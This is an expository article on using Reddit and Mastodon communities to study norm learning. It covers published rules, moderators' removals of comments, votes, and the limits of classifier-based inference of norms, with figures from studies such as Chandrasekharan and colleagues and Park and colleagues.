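# Online communities with explicit rules as test cases for norm learning

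## Why online communities are used to study norm learning

Norm learning is the attempt to have a machine, today usually a language model, infer what a particular group of people accepts and rejects. Researchers often test it on Reddit, a discussion site with more than a million topic-based groups, called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. Many subreddits publish rules, and outsiders can collect traces of how moderators and members react to each message. Researchers can therefore compare a model's judgment of a message with the group's.

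Kasunic and Kaufman's *At Least the Pizzas You Make Are Hot* (2018) studies r/RoastMe, a subreddit whose members post photographs of themselves for others to ridicule. The remark in the title is an ordinary joke about someone's looks there, but it would be a plain insult under a stranger's photograph in a cookery forum. Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *PluRule* that r/RoastMe encourages satirical insults about appearance that would break civility rules in most other subreddits. *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit* (2019) lists name-calling among macro norm violations, which are breaches of norms that moderators enforce across most of Reddit. The list is based on 100 statistical classifiers, each for one subreddit, of which at least 85 predicted that their subreddit would remove the comments in question.

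A learner cannot tell the two cases apart by the words alone, since they are the same, and knowing the author would not help much either. In *The Strange Case of Jekyll and Hyde*, Jung, Asati and colleagues found 17,337 users who took part both in r/RoastMe and in r/ToastMe, where members post photographs and receive compliments. Predictive models could identify these users by traits such as their activity and popularity, but not by their writing, which resembled that of ordinary members in whichever subreddit they were posting. Because the standard depends on the place, the learner needs to know where the message appeared and that the person in the photograph asked to be mocked. Allison, Bussey and Sweller write in *'I'm going to hell for laughing at this'* that r/RoastMe's users post with the explicit expectation of mockery.

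Experienced members of r/RoastMe know more than that insults are allowed, and a learner also needs to know where the limits are. Inverse's *The strange psychology of Reddit's r/RoastMe* reports that moderators remove comments that cross from humour into abuse. Another rule forbids any hint of wishing the poster physical harm. Kasunic and Kaufman interviewed sixteen participants and found that roasters rely heavily on imagining the target's point of view.

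### How Reddit is governed

Reddit's user agreement and content policy bind every subreddit. Fiesler, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Reddit Rules! Characterizing an Ecosystem of Governance*, describe two further layers of rules below these. Reddiquette is a sitewide list of 56 guidelines written by users. Each subreddit may also add its own rules, which its moderators set and usually post in a sidebar. The user agreement lets subreddits make and enforce these rules as they see fit, within its terms. The company sometimes steps in, as in June 2015, when it banned five subreddits for harassing individuals.

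Moderators enforce the rules day to day. They can remove posts and ban users, and ordinary users can report violations to them. Moderators are unpaid and are usually regulars of the community; Kachwala and colleagues cite an estimate that their labour was worth more than $3.4 million in 2020. Many use AutoModerator, a bot that each subreddit configures to act on messages that come from particular users or websites or contain words from a preset list. This matters for learning norms from removals, because a removed comment looks the same whether a moderator reviewed it or it triggered a word filter.

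Members also determine how prominently each message appears by voting it up or down. Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, treat voting as a form of moderation distributed across the whole community, alongside the centralised kind that a few moderators carry out.

### What a norm is

A norm is a standard of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow, whether or not it is written down. A rule is a norm or requirement that a community's moderators have written and published. Chandrasekharan and colleagues call the two "loosely coupled" on Reddit, since moderators sometimes enforce a norm behind the scenes before making it a rule. A sanction is a penalty for breaking a norm or rule, such as a removed message, a ban or a scolding reply. Approval is a sign that members welcome a message, and on Reddit this is most often an upvote.

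The definition of a norm leans on the word "expect", and the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given the most exact account of what that involves. In *The Rules We Live By*, a chapter of her 2006 book on social norms, she considers a standard of conduct *R*, a type of situation *S* and a population *P*. The situation must be one in which people's interests conflict although all could gain from restraint. *R* is a social norm in *P* if a large enough part of *P* consists of people who meet two conditions:

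1. Each knows that *R* exists and that it applies in *S*.
2. Each prefers to conform to *R* in *S*, on condition that (a) enough others conform, as far as he or she believes, and (b) enough others expect the same of him or her. For some people (b) must be stronger: the others also want conformity and may punish or reward.

Belief (a) is an empirical expectation, and belief (b) is a normative expectation. The preference depends on both. Someone who would act the same way regardless of what others did or thought has a habit, such as brushing their teeth in the morning (Bicchieri's example), or a moral conviction.

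She uses game theory to show how these expectations affect behaviour. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated. If a norm of cooperation exists and each player expects the other to follow it, both prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome. The game then has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Similarly, roasters show restraint as long as they expect it of one another. A crueller joke may win more laughs, but if everybody went further than the last person, few people would keep posting their photographs.

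Two features of Bicchieri's definition matter for research on Reddit. It makes norms relative to a population, which may be a handful of people or a nation, so a subreddit qualifies just as a country does. It also separates norms from visible behaviour. People can follow a norm that most of them privately dislike, each believing that the others sincerely support it. They can also avoid situations where a norm would apply, as the Ik of Uganda did when they mended their roofs at night to avoid offers of help that they would have to reciprocate.

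The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes a rival to the view that norms can rest on expectations with little private conviction behind them. On this account, by Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood, a principle is a norm in a group only if a significant proportion of members themselves hold attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know this. That rules out a norm that nearly everyone follows but hardly anyone approves of. A record of compliance in a subreddit would not show whether members approved of the rule.

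Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, distinguish injunctive norms, which concern what most others approve or disapprove of, from descriptive norms, which concern what most others do, and argue that the two sometimes conflict. Descriptive norms are easy to compute from an archive. *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) defines a subreddit's "toxicity norm" as the share of its content that is toxic. In 35,840 subreddits, this share was steady from month to month and clearly different from the sitewide average of 2.4%, with about 95% of them below the average and 5% above it. Because the share measures only conduct, it cannot show whether members of a rude subreddit like the rudeness or merely put up with it, which is a question about injunctive norms.

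### A subreddit as a small culture

Culture is hard to measure, so researchers who want to score a model need an operational definition, meaning a measurable stand-in for the concept. Cross-national studies often use nationality. Research on Reddit uses the subreddit, and then defines the subreddit's norms by some record of what its moderators publish or enforce, or of what its members reward. Every such proxy loses something, but subreddits have practical advantages over nations.

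Every Reddit message belongs to exactly one subreddit, so researchers don't have to decide which culture it came from, although the same person can belong to several, as users of both r/RoastMe and r/ToastMe do. Many subreddits also have written rules, worded by their own moderators. An anthropologist studying what happens to people who break a village's norms may wait months for a case, whereas a large subreddit produces sanctions every day, along with a running count of approval.

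Bicchieri points out that people mostly do not do what a norm forbids, and an observer cannot tell whether they refrain because of the norm or for some other reason. Newcomers to a foreign country learn such prohibitions slowly, by accidentally breaking them. Recorded sanctions solve this problem, because an archive of removed comments shows other people's mistakes and how the community responded to each.

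The greatest advantage of online communities is that researchers can compare them. Thousands of subreddits share a language, a voting system and a sitewide policy but have different norms. Fiesler and colleagues suggest using this to study how groups make rules while holding technical design and outside policy fixed, though they also warn that Reddit's design shapes what communities value, so the two are hard to separate. Park, Seering and Bernstein (2022), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities*, call the site a good test-bed for similar reasons. Researchers can also ask what would have happened to the same comment in a different subreddit.

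Online communities also enforce a wider range of norms than research on toxic language usually covers. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) examined 51,000 conversations from 3,200 subreddits and found that hate speech accounted for only a small minority of moderator interventions. A model that is good at recognizing offensive content in general would still have to learn most of what moderators do.

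### Four kinds of data, and what each leaves out

Rule text is the easiest evidence to access. It shows what moderators decided to publish, but not whether they act on it. When Fiesler and colleagues examined 1,000 subreddits by hand, they found rules in only 523 of them, and only 21% of the rules mentioned any consequence for breaking them. Readers also have to interpret the wording. For example, the r/RoastMe rule on abuse states that there is "a clear line between humor and abuse", which doesn't help them find the line.

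Removed comments are closer to practice than written rules are. Chandrasekharan and colleagues saved comments as they appeared and checked a day later which ones moderators had taken down, so they could read messages that the public no longer could. Such data show that a particular message drew a sanction in a particular place, but the reason has to be inferred. The researchers defined norms as the themes that emerge from the removed comments, so the norms depend partly on how an analyst groups those comments. Comments that stay up are even harder to interpret. Park and colleagues estimated that moderators on the most popular subreddits removed only about one in twenty comments that violated macro norms in 2016, and one in ten in 2020. Some subreddits also deliberately permit what the macro norms forbid, so an insult may stay up because nobody noticed it or because the community enjoyed it.

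Removing a comment does not show why a moderator objected to it, but moderators sometimes reply in public to say which rule it broke. Kachwala and colleagues used such replies to build PluRule, a test in which a model picks the broken rule from the community's own list. A reply shows the reason the moderator gave, but it does not prove that this was the deciding reason. Moderators also remove some comments without explanation, and the explained cases may differ from these, perhaps because they fit a written rule more neatly.

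Votes are evidence of what members approve of, which the other three sources barely cover, since a comment can follow every rule and still be unwanted. *VASTU* (2026) uses highly upvoted content to study what communities reward in practice. A vote count directly measures the balance of reactions among those who voted. It does not show whether they found the message funny or true, or whether they were regular members. Votes also make a message more prominent, so more people see it and can vote on it.

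On Bicchieri's account, a norm exists when enough people know of a rule and prefer to follow it, provided that they hold certain expectations about one another. None of the four kinds of data directly records this knowledge, preference or set of expectations. In laboratory experiments, researchers can ask people what they think others will do and what they think others expect of them. Reddit's archives instead contain the comments, posted rules and sanctions that members see and presumably use to form those beliefs. A model that predicts removals well has learned something about moderators' conduct, but showing that members share a norm requires further argument.

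Every experiment on these communities raises the question of whether its data capture the community's norms or only the habits of a few moderators and the tastes of the people who voted. A second question is whether a model's success or failure on Reddit is evidence about larger cultures. Bicchieri's definition of a norm applies to nations as well as subreddits, so it does not rule out this inference. But results from Reddit may not carry over to nations, because few nations publish a list of their norms and most people do not join a nation as easily as they join a subreddit.

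## What written community rules record

Fiesler and colleagues drew their 1,000 subreddits at random from 10,000 of the most active, leaving out any that were private, empty or not in English. The 523 that had rules had 3,789 in total, or about seven each. Three researchers agreed on 24 types of rule after working through an initial 300, and the team then coded the full set by hand. One rule could belong to several types. For example, r/otterable's rule "Your post must contain otters" counts as prescriptive, because it tells people what to do, and as an off-topic rule, because it limits the subject of posts. Because no type covers otters, the coding does not record the part of the rule that is specific to r/otterable.

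The same researchers then trained statistical classifiers on these labels and ran them on 100,000 subreddits. They detected rules in 23,752, about a quarter. The share was higher in the hand-coded sample, at 52%, probably because the larger set includes many barely active communities. The classifiers are unreliable for particular types of rule. They found harassment rules in only 3% of the subreddits with rules, whereas hand coding found them in 24%, and the difference in popularity between the two sets is unlikely to explain so wide a gap.

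In the hand count, 97% of the subreddits with rules had at least one about content or behaviour, a very broad category. About 45% had a rule about the format of posts, 40% had one about personality (such as "be civil"), 39% had one about staying on topic and 26% had one about advertising. Only 20% had a rule against hate speech.

A subreddit's rules depend more on its topic than on its size. Fiesler and colleagues found no significant relationship between any type of rule and the number of subscribers, moderators or active users, though some types were more common in subreddits that Reddit ranked as more popular. Among art subreddits with rules, 85% regulated format and 56% copyright. Entertainment subreddits were the most likely to have a rule about spoilers (44%), and politics subreddits often (78%) banned "personal armies", or attempts to recruit members for a campaign against somebody.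 These percentages come from small groups (the sample contained only 17 politics subreddits, for example), and the researchers offer them as observations rather than firm results. Of the 75 subreddits that seemed to be private hangouts for a few friends, only 6% had any rules.

### Following rules over time

In *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), Leibmann, Weld and colleagues studied fewer communities but followed them for more than five years. They used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to recover 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 communities, covering April 2018 to December 2023. These communities accounted for about two thirds of all Reddit activity. On average, a community's list of rules stayed unchanged for 378 days.

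To classify so many rules, the researchers first devised 17 attributes by hand, covering a rule's tone ("Be nice" or "Don't be mean"), its target (the content of a post, its format or the person posting) and its topic. GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, then labelled each rule after seeing six similar examples that a person had labelled. The researchers checked its labels against 200 rules that two people had coded, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. They report its average score as 0.74 in one place and 0.81 in another, compared with 0.80 for human experts. GPT-4o did worse on rules about who may take part (0.61).

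At any given time, about 90% of the communities had a rule about the content of posts, 75% had one about spam or low-quality material, and 72% had one about respect for others. Only 21% had a rule that treated some users differently from others, for instance by requiring approval before they could post. The difference between the 72% and the earlier 24% for harassment doesn't show that civility rules tripled, because Leibmann and colleagues' category also includes hate speech, trolling and general appeals for respect, and their sample leans towards busier communities.

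The researchers also studied what members thought of how their communities were run, using a fine-tuned language model to find 3.8 million public posts and comments about moderators and governance and classify them as positive, neutral or negative. In the average community, 11% were positive and 32% negative. The researchers then looked at 6,645 times a community added a rule, comparing these shares in the year before with those in successive two-month periods afterwards. Immediately after the change, the positive share rose by 0.61 percentage points and the negative share fell by 0.77. After about six months, neither differed significantly from its starting level.

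Leibmann and colleagues suspect that members were responding partly to the sign that moderators were paying attention, which would explain why the benefit wore off. This part of the study did not compare these communities with similar ones that added no rule, so the rule may not have caused the improvement. The measure also covers opinions about moderators in general, so it doesn't show whether people obeyed the rule. Still, the wording of the rule stayed the same throughout, so a learner that reads only the wording would miss this change in how members saw their moderators.

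### Why communities adopt rules

Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 40 leaders of 34 online communities in 2022 and found that solving problems was only one reason communities write rules. The leaders came from subreddits, fan-written encyclopedias on the site Fandom, and the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers, many of which use software called Mastodon. Their paper, *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, gives an example of rules written to solve a problem. Members of a subreddit for swapping goods by post pushed out moderators who had done nothing about scams, and the new moderators at once required photographs as verification and a payment method suited to buying goods.

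Few of these leaders had drawn up rules when they founded their communities. Most looked for a template, and one, a lawyer, compared this to reading other people's contracts before drafting your own. Some Fediverse leaders copied another server's entire list and never changed it. Mastodon.social, which belongs to Mastodon's creator, was a favourite source. Fediverse administrators can block a whole server and cut its members off from their own, so a respectable list of rules helps persuade other administrators that a server is moderated.

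Leaders on Reddit and Fandom hardly mentioned this motive and were more concerned with setting their community apart from its neighbours. One moderator ran two question-and-answer subreddits, one with strict rules to keep it rigorous and one with loose rules so that people could ask almost anything. Newcomers can tell from the loose rules that they are not in the strict subreddit.

Kiene and colleagues connect the copying to a theory in organisational sociology that organisations adopt formal structures as "myths" that make them look legitimate, whether or not the structures solve any problem. A rule is ceremonial if a community keeps it mainly to look legitimate. The interviews are good evidence that some leaders cared about appearances, but they do not show that anyone left the copied rules unenforced. The researchers recruited from clusters of communities with similar rules, so copying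 may be less common elsewhere.

Fiesler and colleagues found little copying on Reddit: only 3% of their hand-coded rules appeared word for word in more than one subreddit. That test misses rules that moderators copied and then reworded, as many of the interviewed leaders did. Van Koevering, Liu and Kleinberg (2026), in *The Bureaucratization of the Internet*, instead studied how kinds of rule spread, using archived pages from 2,281 subreddits between 2011 and 2023. A language model sorted the rules into 12 categories. It agreed with the majority of three human coders on only 67% of a test sample, although the coders did not agree with one another much better.

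They grouped the subreddits by latent class analysis, a method that assumes each community belongs to one of several hidden types. If *y* is a subreddit's full set of answers to "does it have a rule of category *j*?", the model gives that set the probability

*P*(*y*) = Σₖ *P*(*k*) Πⱼ *P*(*yⱼ* | *k*)

where *P*(*k*) is the share of subreddits of type *k* and *P*(*yⱼ* | *k*) is the chance that a subreddit of that type gives the answer *yⱼ*. Seven types fitted best. A "Content Curation" subreddit, for instance, is practically certain to have a rule on format and has a 94% chance of one on staying on topic, while a "Minimalist" subreddit has few rules of any kind. Between 2011 and 2013, 37–51% of subreddits were Minimalist when the archive first recorded their rules. In later years, new subreddits increasingly started with a ready-made set.

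The researchers studied how rules spread by modelling, for every ordered pair of active subreddits in each month, whether one adopted a rule or type of rule that the other already had. Larger subreddits were more likely to adopt on all 19 outcomes. Similar topics also made adoption more likely for several kinds of rule, most clearly those about staying on topic. If two subreddits shared a moderator, the odds that one would adopt the other's off-topic rule more than doubled. Sharing users never had a significant positive effect. This suggests that moderators, rather than ordinary members, carry rules between communities, though the researchers inferred this from timing and could not observe it directly. Subreddits on the same topic may also adopt the same rule independently because they face the same problem.

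Reddit itself influenced which rules communities wrote down. In June 2020 it introduced a policy against hate speech and banned a number of subreddits. Subreddits then became less likely to adopt hate speech rules that others already had, presumably because the company was now policing hate speech itself. So a subreddit without such a rule may be no more tolerant of hate speech than one with it.

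Van Koevering and colleagues' data do not support their description of the overall drift towards heavier regulation as "irreversible". They counted 1,160 moves from a lighter type to a heavier one within a month, but also 796 in the other direction, and 504 occasions on which a subreddit removed its whole rulebook. Some of the moves in both directions may also be classification errors, because the labels are so uncertain.

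Larger servers also have more rules on Mastodon, where no company sets policy for all the servers. In *Federating Governance*, Muralidharan, Ahn and Truong (2026) collected 28,910 rules from 6,660 servers. A server with ten times as many users had on average 34% more rules and 53% more words in them, and its rules scored about eight points lower on a standard readability scale. Being connected to more servers made much less difference. This is compatible with leaders copying rules to satisfy other administrators, because a server with few connections has as much reason to look respectable as one with many. The study compared servers of different sizes at a single time, so it does not show that a given server adds rules as it grows.

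Hate speech, harassment and illegal content were the main subjects of rules on both large and small Mastodon servers, and a server's topic made little difference to the kinds of rules it had. This similarity could come from copying, similar laws or shared values. The study also tracked 60 servers as many people left Twitter for Mastodon. Only 19% changed their rules noticeably between October 2022 and January 2023, and 10% did so in the following year. Perhaps the old rules still suited the newcomers, or nobody got around to revising them.

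### What a learner can conclude from a rule

Two Mastodon servers could have the same ten rules, word for word, for different reasons. One administrator may have written the list after years of disputes, while the other may have pasted it in on the first day to reassure other servers. A model trained on rule text would treat both servers as having the same norms. Only a record of how each administrator responds to violations could distinguish the two servers.

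Outdated rules cause a similar problem. One subreddit moderator told Kiene and colleagues that the team sometimes noticed its rules no longer reflected how it enforced them, and rewrote them to match. Until then, anyone learning from the rules page would have learned an earlier practice. The problem is worse for datasets such as PluRule, which match old comments to present-day rules, because a moderator may have removed a comment under wording that has since changed.

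Other norms are never written down. A leader of a Fandom wiki described a major overhaul of its rules as a way to collect "all the unwritten rules", which members had evidently been following for some time. The leader of one small Fediverse server saw no need to change its rules, because the members more or less knew each other and caused no trouble. If moderators tend to write rules after incidents, then a list of rules over-represents the things people are tempted to do. A subreddit for the bereaved may have no rule against mocking the dead because nobody has ever done it. Inferring norms from removed comments has the same problem, because a norm that nobody breaks produces no removals.

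A published rule is a public commitment, whatever its origin. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement may depart from the written rules, but point out that the rules are visible to everyone and align members' and moderators' expectations. If moderators remove a post, the person who wrote it can ask which rule it broke, and a member who is being harassed can cite the rule against harassment and demand that moderators apply it, even if the founder copied that rule from mastodon.social. In Bicchieri's terms, a posted rule gives each member some reason to believe that others know of the standard and expect people to meet it.

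Written rules are a stronger commitment when members can hold moderators to them. Subreddit leaders told Kiene and colleagues that they ran surveys and polls on their rules, and some worried that valued contributors would leave if ignored. One team asked its members what to do about advertisements from corporate blogs and made their answer a rule. Yet none of the communities in the study gave members a binding say, and several Fediverse administrators thought that paying for the server entitled them to run it as they liked. A model that has learned a community's written rules can identify what members can fairly ask of the moderators, but it may still fail to predict what the moderators will do.

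## Inferring norms from 2.8 million removed comments

A rules page can be copied, outdated or incomplete, so a record of what moderators actually remove may be better evidence of a community's norms. Chandrasekharan and colleagues built such a record in 2016 and 2017. Researchers still use it; *MoMoE* (2025), a framework for AI-assisted moderation, takes its 30 test subreddits from it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues also tried to establish how widely each norm is shared. They call a norm macro if moderators enforce it across most of Reddit, meso if across a group of subreddits, and micro if only in individual, unusual ones.

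### Collecting the comments

The researchers ran their save-and-recheck procedure from May 2016 to March 2017 on r/all, a combined feed of public subreddits. Reddit replaces the text of a comment with "removed" if a moderator took it down and with "deleted" if the author did. The researchers left out comments that authors had deleted, which they considered ethically different.

This produced 4.6 million removed comments. The researchers discarded about 100,000 that were AutoModerator's own notices to users. They also discarded just over a million replies to removed comments, because moderators often remove every reply beneath an offending comment, including those that broke no norm. Keeping only English-language subreddits with at least 5,000 removed comments left 2,831,664 comments from 100 subreddits.

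The researchers chose these subreddits by number of removals, not by size. Most were very large, with 5.76 million subscribers on average, but r/PurplePillDebate qualified with only 16,000. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, contributed 184,168 comments, more than any other subreddit. The sample therefore favours communities where moderators intervene often and excludes those whose members rarely need correcting.

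### One classifier for each subreddit

The researchers trained a classifier for each subreddit on its removed comments and an equal number of comments that were still up after a day, some of which were probably violations that moderators had missed. They used FastText, a software library that represents each word, and each run of two or three words, as a list of numbers. It averages these lists over the comment and calculates from the average whether the comment resembles the removed ones. The classifier doesn't use the conversation around a comment, and word order counts only within those short runs.

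On comments held back from training, the classifiers had an average F1 score of 71.4%. Guessing at random would score about 50% on this balanced test. The paper does not specify whether the 71.4% refers to the "removed" class alone. If it does, flagging every comment for removal would score 67%. The classifiers had learned something about each subreddit but made many mistakes.

### From predictions to norms

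The researchers then ran all 2.8 million removed comments through all 100 classifiers. This produced about 283 million predictions of whether a subreddit's moderators would have removed a particular comment if someone had posted it there. Real archives don't contain this information because hardly anyone posts the same comment in 100 subreddits.

To find macro norms, the researchers took the comments that at least 96 of the 100 classifiers flagged. For the other two levels, they first grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to flag the same comments. Grouping by vocabulary would mostly have sorted the subreddits by topic, since a comment that breaks a norm in r/nba is still about basketball. K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, separated the groups most clearly when they set the number of groups to ten. Six groups had between 3 and 43 members. The other four were single subreddits: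 r/AskReddit, r/askscience, r/BlackPeopleTwitter and r/creepyPMs.

Some of the groups make intuitive sense. Several gaming subreddits ended up together, as did r/science, r/AskHistorians and r/NeutralPolitics, which are all known for strict moderation. The group of 43 is harder to interpret because it includes r/The_Donald, r/hillaryclinton and r/SuicideWatch.

For each group *G*, the researchers ranked every comment *c* by the ratio

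*R*(*c*) = (share of classifiers in *G* that flag *c*) / (share of classifiers outside *G* that flag *c*)

and kept the top 1%. If five of the six gaming classifiers flag a comment and ten of the other 94 do, the ratio is about 8.

The researchers then used latent Dirichlet allocation, a topic-modelling method that treats each comment as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. They extracted ten topics for each set of comments. Three annotators independently read ten high-ranking comments from each topic, wrote a line or two on why moderators might have removed them, and settled their differences. They could not identify a norm in 32 of the 100 topics and dropped those. They identified 8 macro, 21 meso and 15 micro norms in the rest. The annotators based this work on about 1,000 of the 2.8 million comments, ten from each topic.

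The macro norms forbid:

- misogynistic slurs
- racist or homophobic hate speech
- personal attacks
- links to pornography
- abuse or criticism of moderators
- verbal attacks on Reddit or on particular subreddits
- telling people that they are too sensitive
- "opposing political views around Donald Trump"

The meso norms are more surprising. Moderators in the group with r/science and r/AskHistorians removed jokes and personal reactions. The gaming group had norms against links to illegal live streams and offers to trade items. Two groups had a norm against comments that only say thank you, perhaps because they clutter long discussions for other readers. Hostility towards Muslims and immigrants appeared as a norm violation only in the group made up of r/videos, r/OldSchoolCool and r/gifs.

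Among the micro norms, r/askscience rejected explanations based on high-school science, and r/creepyPMs, a support forum, rejected comments that argued with or undermined the person posting. r/AskReddit had a norm against citing Wikipedia, although no written rule mentioned it. Chandrasekharan and colleagues report that far more of the norms they found had no matching written rule than had one, which is the best reason to study removals.

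The micro norms are also the least certain. Some are not specific to one subreddit, by the study's own evidence: the norm against bare thanks is on the meso list for two groups and on the micro list for r/AskReddit and r/askscience. A more serious problem is that moderators had removed every comment in the table from the subreddit where it was posted. If only the r/askscience classifier flags a comment from r/relationships, the r/relationships classifier has missed one of its own subreddit's removals. Searching for comments that only one classifier flags will therefore tend to collect the other classifiers' errors, and the procedure did not require a micro norm's comments to come from the subreddit the norm was assigned to. There is also always a top 1%, even if a classifier differs from the rest only by chance. The researchers mention classifier noise as one possible reason why the annotators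 could not interpret 32 topics.

### Labelling 40,000 comments

The follow-up, *Hybrid Approaches to Detect Comments Violating Macro Norms on Reddit*, released the removed comments publicly and labelled over 40,000 of them with one of the eight macro norms. The aim was to let others train classifiers that recognise a particular kind of violation instead of just predicting removal.

This paper sets the threshold for a macro norm at 85 of the 100 classifiers rather than 96, and does not explain the change. Its list of eight macro norms is essentially the same, but this is not independent confirmation, because the paper describes extracting the norms as part of the earlier study.

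The researchers used the threshold only to choose the comments from which they built the topics. To assign labels, they applied the finished topic model to all 2.8 million removed comments and took the 5,000 that best fitted each norm's topic. A comment labelled "personal attack" is therefore one whose vocabulary fits a topic that three people named personal attacks after reading ten examples. It need not have met the 85-classifier threshold, and the same comment can appear under several norms. The researchers acknowledge that some of the labels will be wrong. The labels may still be useful as rough training examples, but they make a poor test because a model could score well just by imitating the topic model.

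### What a classifier's vote means

Both papers describe macro norms as norms that moderators enforce in most of the subreddits, but their evidence is that most of the classifiers flagged certain comments. A flag means that a comment resembles those a subreddit's moderators remove, but the moderators might still have left it up. This difference matters in practice because *Crossmod* (2019), a moderation tool for Reddit, also relies on an ensemble of classifiers trained on moderators' past decisions.

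An invented example shows how this could mislead. A subreddit for chess beginners has an unusual norm: members may not insult themselves, because it discourages everyone else. Its moderators remove the comment "I'm an idiot, I lost my queen again." Suppose each classifier adds up a score for every word and flags a comment whose total is above 1. Only two of the comment's words have nonzero scores.

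| Subreddit | "idiot" | "lost" | Total | Classifier's prediction | What moderators would do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess beginners | 2 | 1 | 3 | Remove | Remove |
| Football | 3 | −1 | 2 | Remove | Leave up |
| News | 2 | 0 | 2 | Remove | Leave up |

In the football and news subreddits, "idiot" has a high score because people there use it to insult one another. Their moderators don't object to self-mockery, but all three classifiers flag the self-mocking comment, so the chess subreddit's local norm looks universal. Adding another 97 classifiers trained on insults would strengthen that false impression.

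Something similar may have happened with the macro norm about Donald Trump. Chandrasekharan and colleagues note that the offending view may be for or against him, depending on the subreddit. Moderators of r/The_Donald and r/EnoughTrumpSpam are unlikely to object to the same comments, and a gaming subreddit might remove both kinds as off-topic. Classifiers that have learned to associate the word "Trump" with removal could flag all of these comments. The list would then combine several norms into one, including two that are opposites.

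Park and colleagues provide a partial test. They trained 97 new classifiers, each a small neural network, on the same removed comments, and the average F1 score was 72.3%. One of the researchers read 1,000 comments to check for violations of the eight macro norms, and found them in only 12% of the comments flagged by 85 to 89 classifiers and 28% of those flagged by 90 or more. These percentages are not error rates for the original study, which considered only comments that moderators had already removed. Some of the remaining comments may also have broken a common norm that is not among the eight. Still, near-unanimous agreement among classifiers was weak evidence that a comment broke a macro norm.

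The reason is that the classifiers were trained on similar insults, so they make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, it would be almost impossible for 80 of the 97 to flag the same harmless comment. But in one of Park and colleagues' samples from r/videos, a quarter of the comments that moderators had left up were flagged by at least 80 classifiers, and human annotators judged only about a fifth of the flagged comments they checked to be violations.

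Mattia Samory, a co-author of the 2018 study, later tested classifiers against moderators' decisions to leave comments up. *On Positive Moderation Decisions* (Samory, 2021) used 49 subreddits that publish logs of their moderators' actions, including approvals, where a moderator reviews a comment and allows it. Classifiers trained in the usual way, on removed comments and comments that no moderator had reviewed, distinguished the two with a median accuracy of 74%. Their accuracy fell to 58% when they had to distinguish removed comments from approved ones. They recognised only 46% of the approved comments and would have removed the rest. The approved comments they misclassified tended to contain swearing, sexual references and the word "you".

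These subreddits had volunteered to make their moderation public, so they may tolerate more rudeness than most. Samory's classifiers were also simpler than FastText. But the result fits the chess example. Moderators have to decide about comments that look like violations, and word-based classifiers perform worst on those comments.

The macro list may still be right. Most large subreddits very likely do remove racist slurs and personal attacks, since Leibmann and colleagues separately found a written rule about respect for others in 72% of the communities they followed. The support is much weaker for norms that appear in the classifiers' results but in no written rule.

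### Reading the criteria word by word

Since the classifiers depend heavily on vocabulary, it helps to see which words they have learned. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) extracted these words from the same removals, adding comments from late 2016 that had stayed up, for the 97 of the 100 subreddits that still exist.

They used a model called the Partial Attention Transformer (PAT), which is built on BERT, an older neural language model. During training, it cuts each comment into two pieces, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and computes a pair of scores *s* for each piece, one for "removed" and one for "kept". It then adds the pairs together:

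*P*(removed) = softmax(*s*(*t*₁) + *s*(*t*₂))

Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the formula uses the probability for "removed". Because the model was trained to score fragments, it can also score a phrase on its own. Kim and colleagues scored thousands of phrases of one to nine words for each subreddit, which let them compare how strongly the same phrase predicts removal across subreddits.

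"Russian", for example, scored 0.96 in r/politics, against an average of 0.56, because users there accused one another of being Russian spies. "Holy shit" scored 0.51 in r/politics and 0.84 in r/history. "Trump" scored only 0.58 in r/politics but 1.00 in r/Games, a subreddit about video games, as one would expect if moderators there considered it off-topic.

Some of the phrases clarify a written rule. In r/fantasyfootball, where people discuss imaginary teams of real players, "should I use" and "thinking about starting" strongly predicted removal. The subreddit bans separate threads about one's own team, and people use these phrases to ask for advice about their teams. Other phrases point to practices that the rules do not mention. In r/Games, the names of certain games and companies had high scores, and the researchers read the comments and found that moderators had often removed criticism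 of game companies. Place names such as "Utah" also scored unusually high there, which Kim and colleagues attribute to strict enforcement of the off-topic rule.

Moderators treat different kinds of personal attack very differently, although the 2018 study grouped them under a single macro norm. Kim and colleagues grouped phrases whose scores rose and fell together across subreddits. Direct insults to someone's intelligence scored 0.84 on average, whereas phrases typical of unwanted advice, such as "let it go", averaged 0.57. One subreddit was much more lenient towards the advice phrases than its treatment of other attacks would suggest, probably because it existed to give advice.

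The researchers compared several models on 100 comments from each subreddit to check that the phrases reflected moderators' decisions. The AUC in the table is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen removed comment above a randomly chosen kept one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained separately on each subreddit | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| PAT, scoring two pieces of the comment | 0.80 | 0.89 |
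| PAT, averaging three-word fragments | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| BERT, trained on 60 subreddits pooled, without their names | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| ChatGPT, told the subreddit's name | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ChatGPT, given the subreddit's rules | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| ChatGPT, told neither | 0.56 | 0.59 |

PAT does almost as well as ordinary BERT when it scores two whole pieces, but noticeably worse when it has only three-word fragments. Short readable phrases therefore capture much, but not all, of what predicts removal. The pooled BERT model reached 0.73 without information about where a comment appeared, so most of what these models can predict is common to many subreddits. Local training added eight points.

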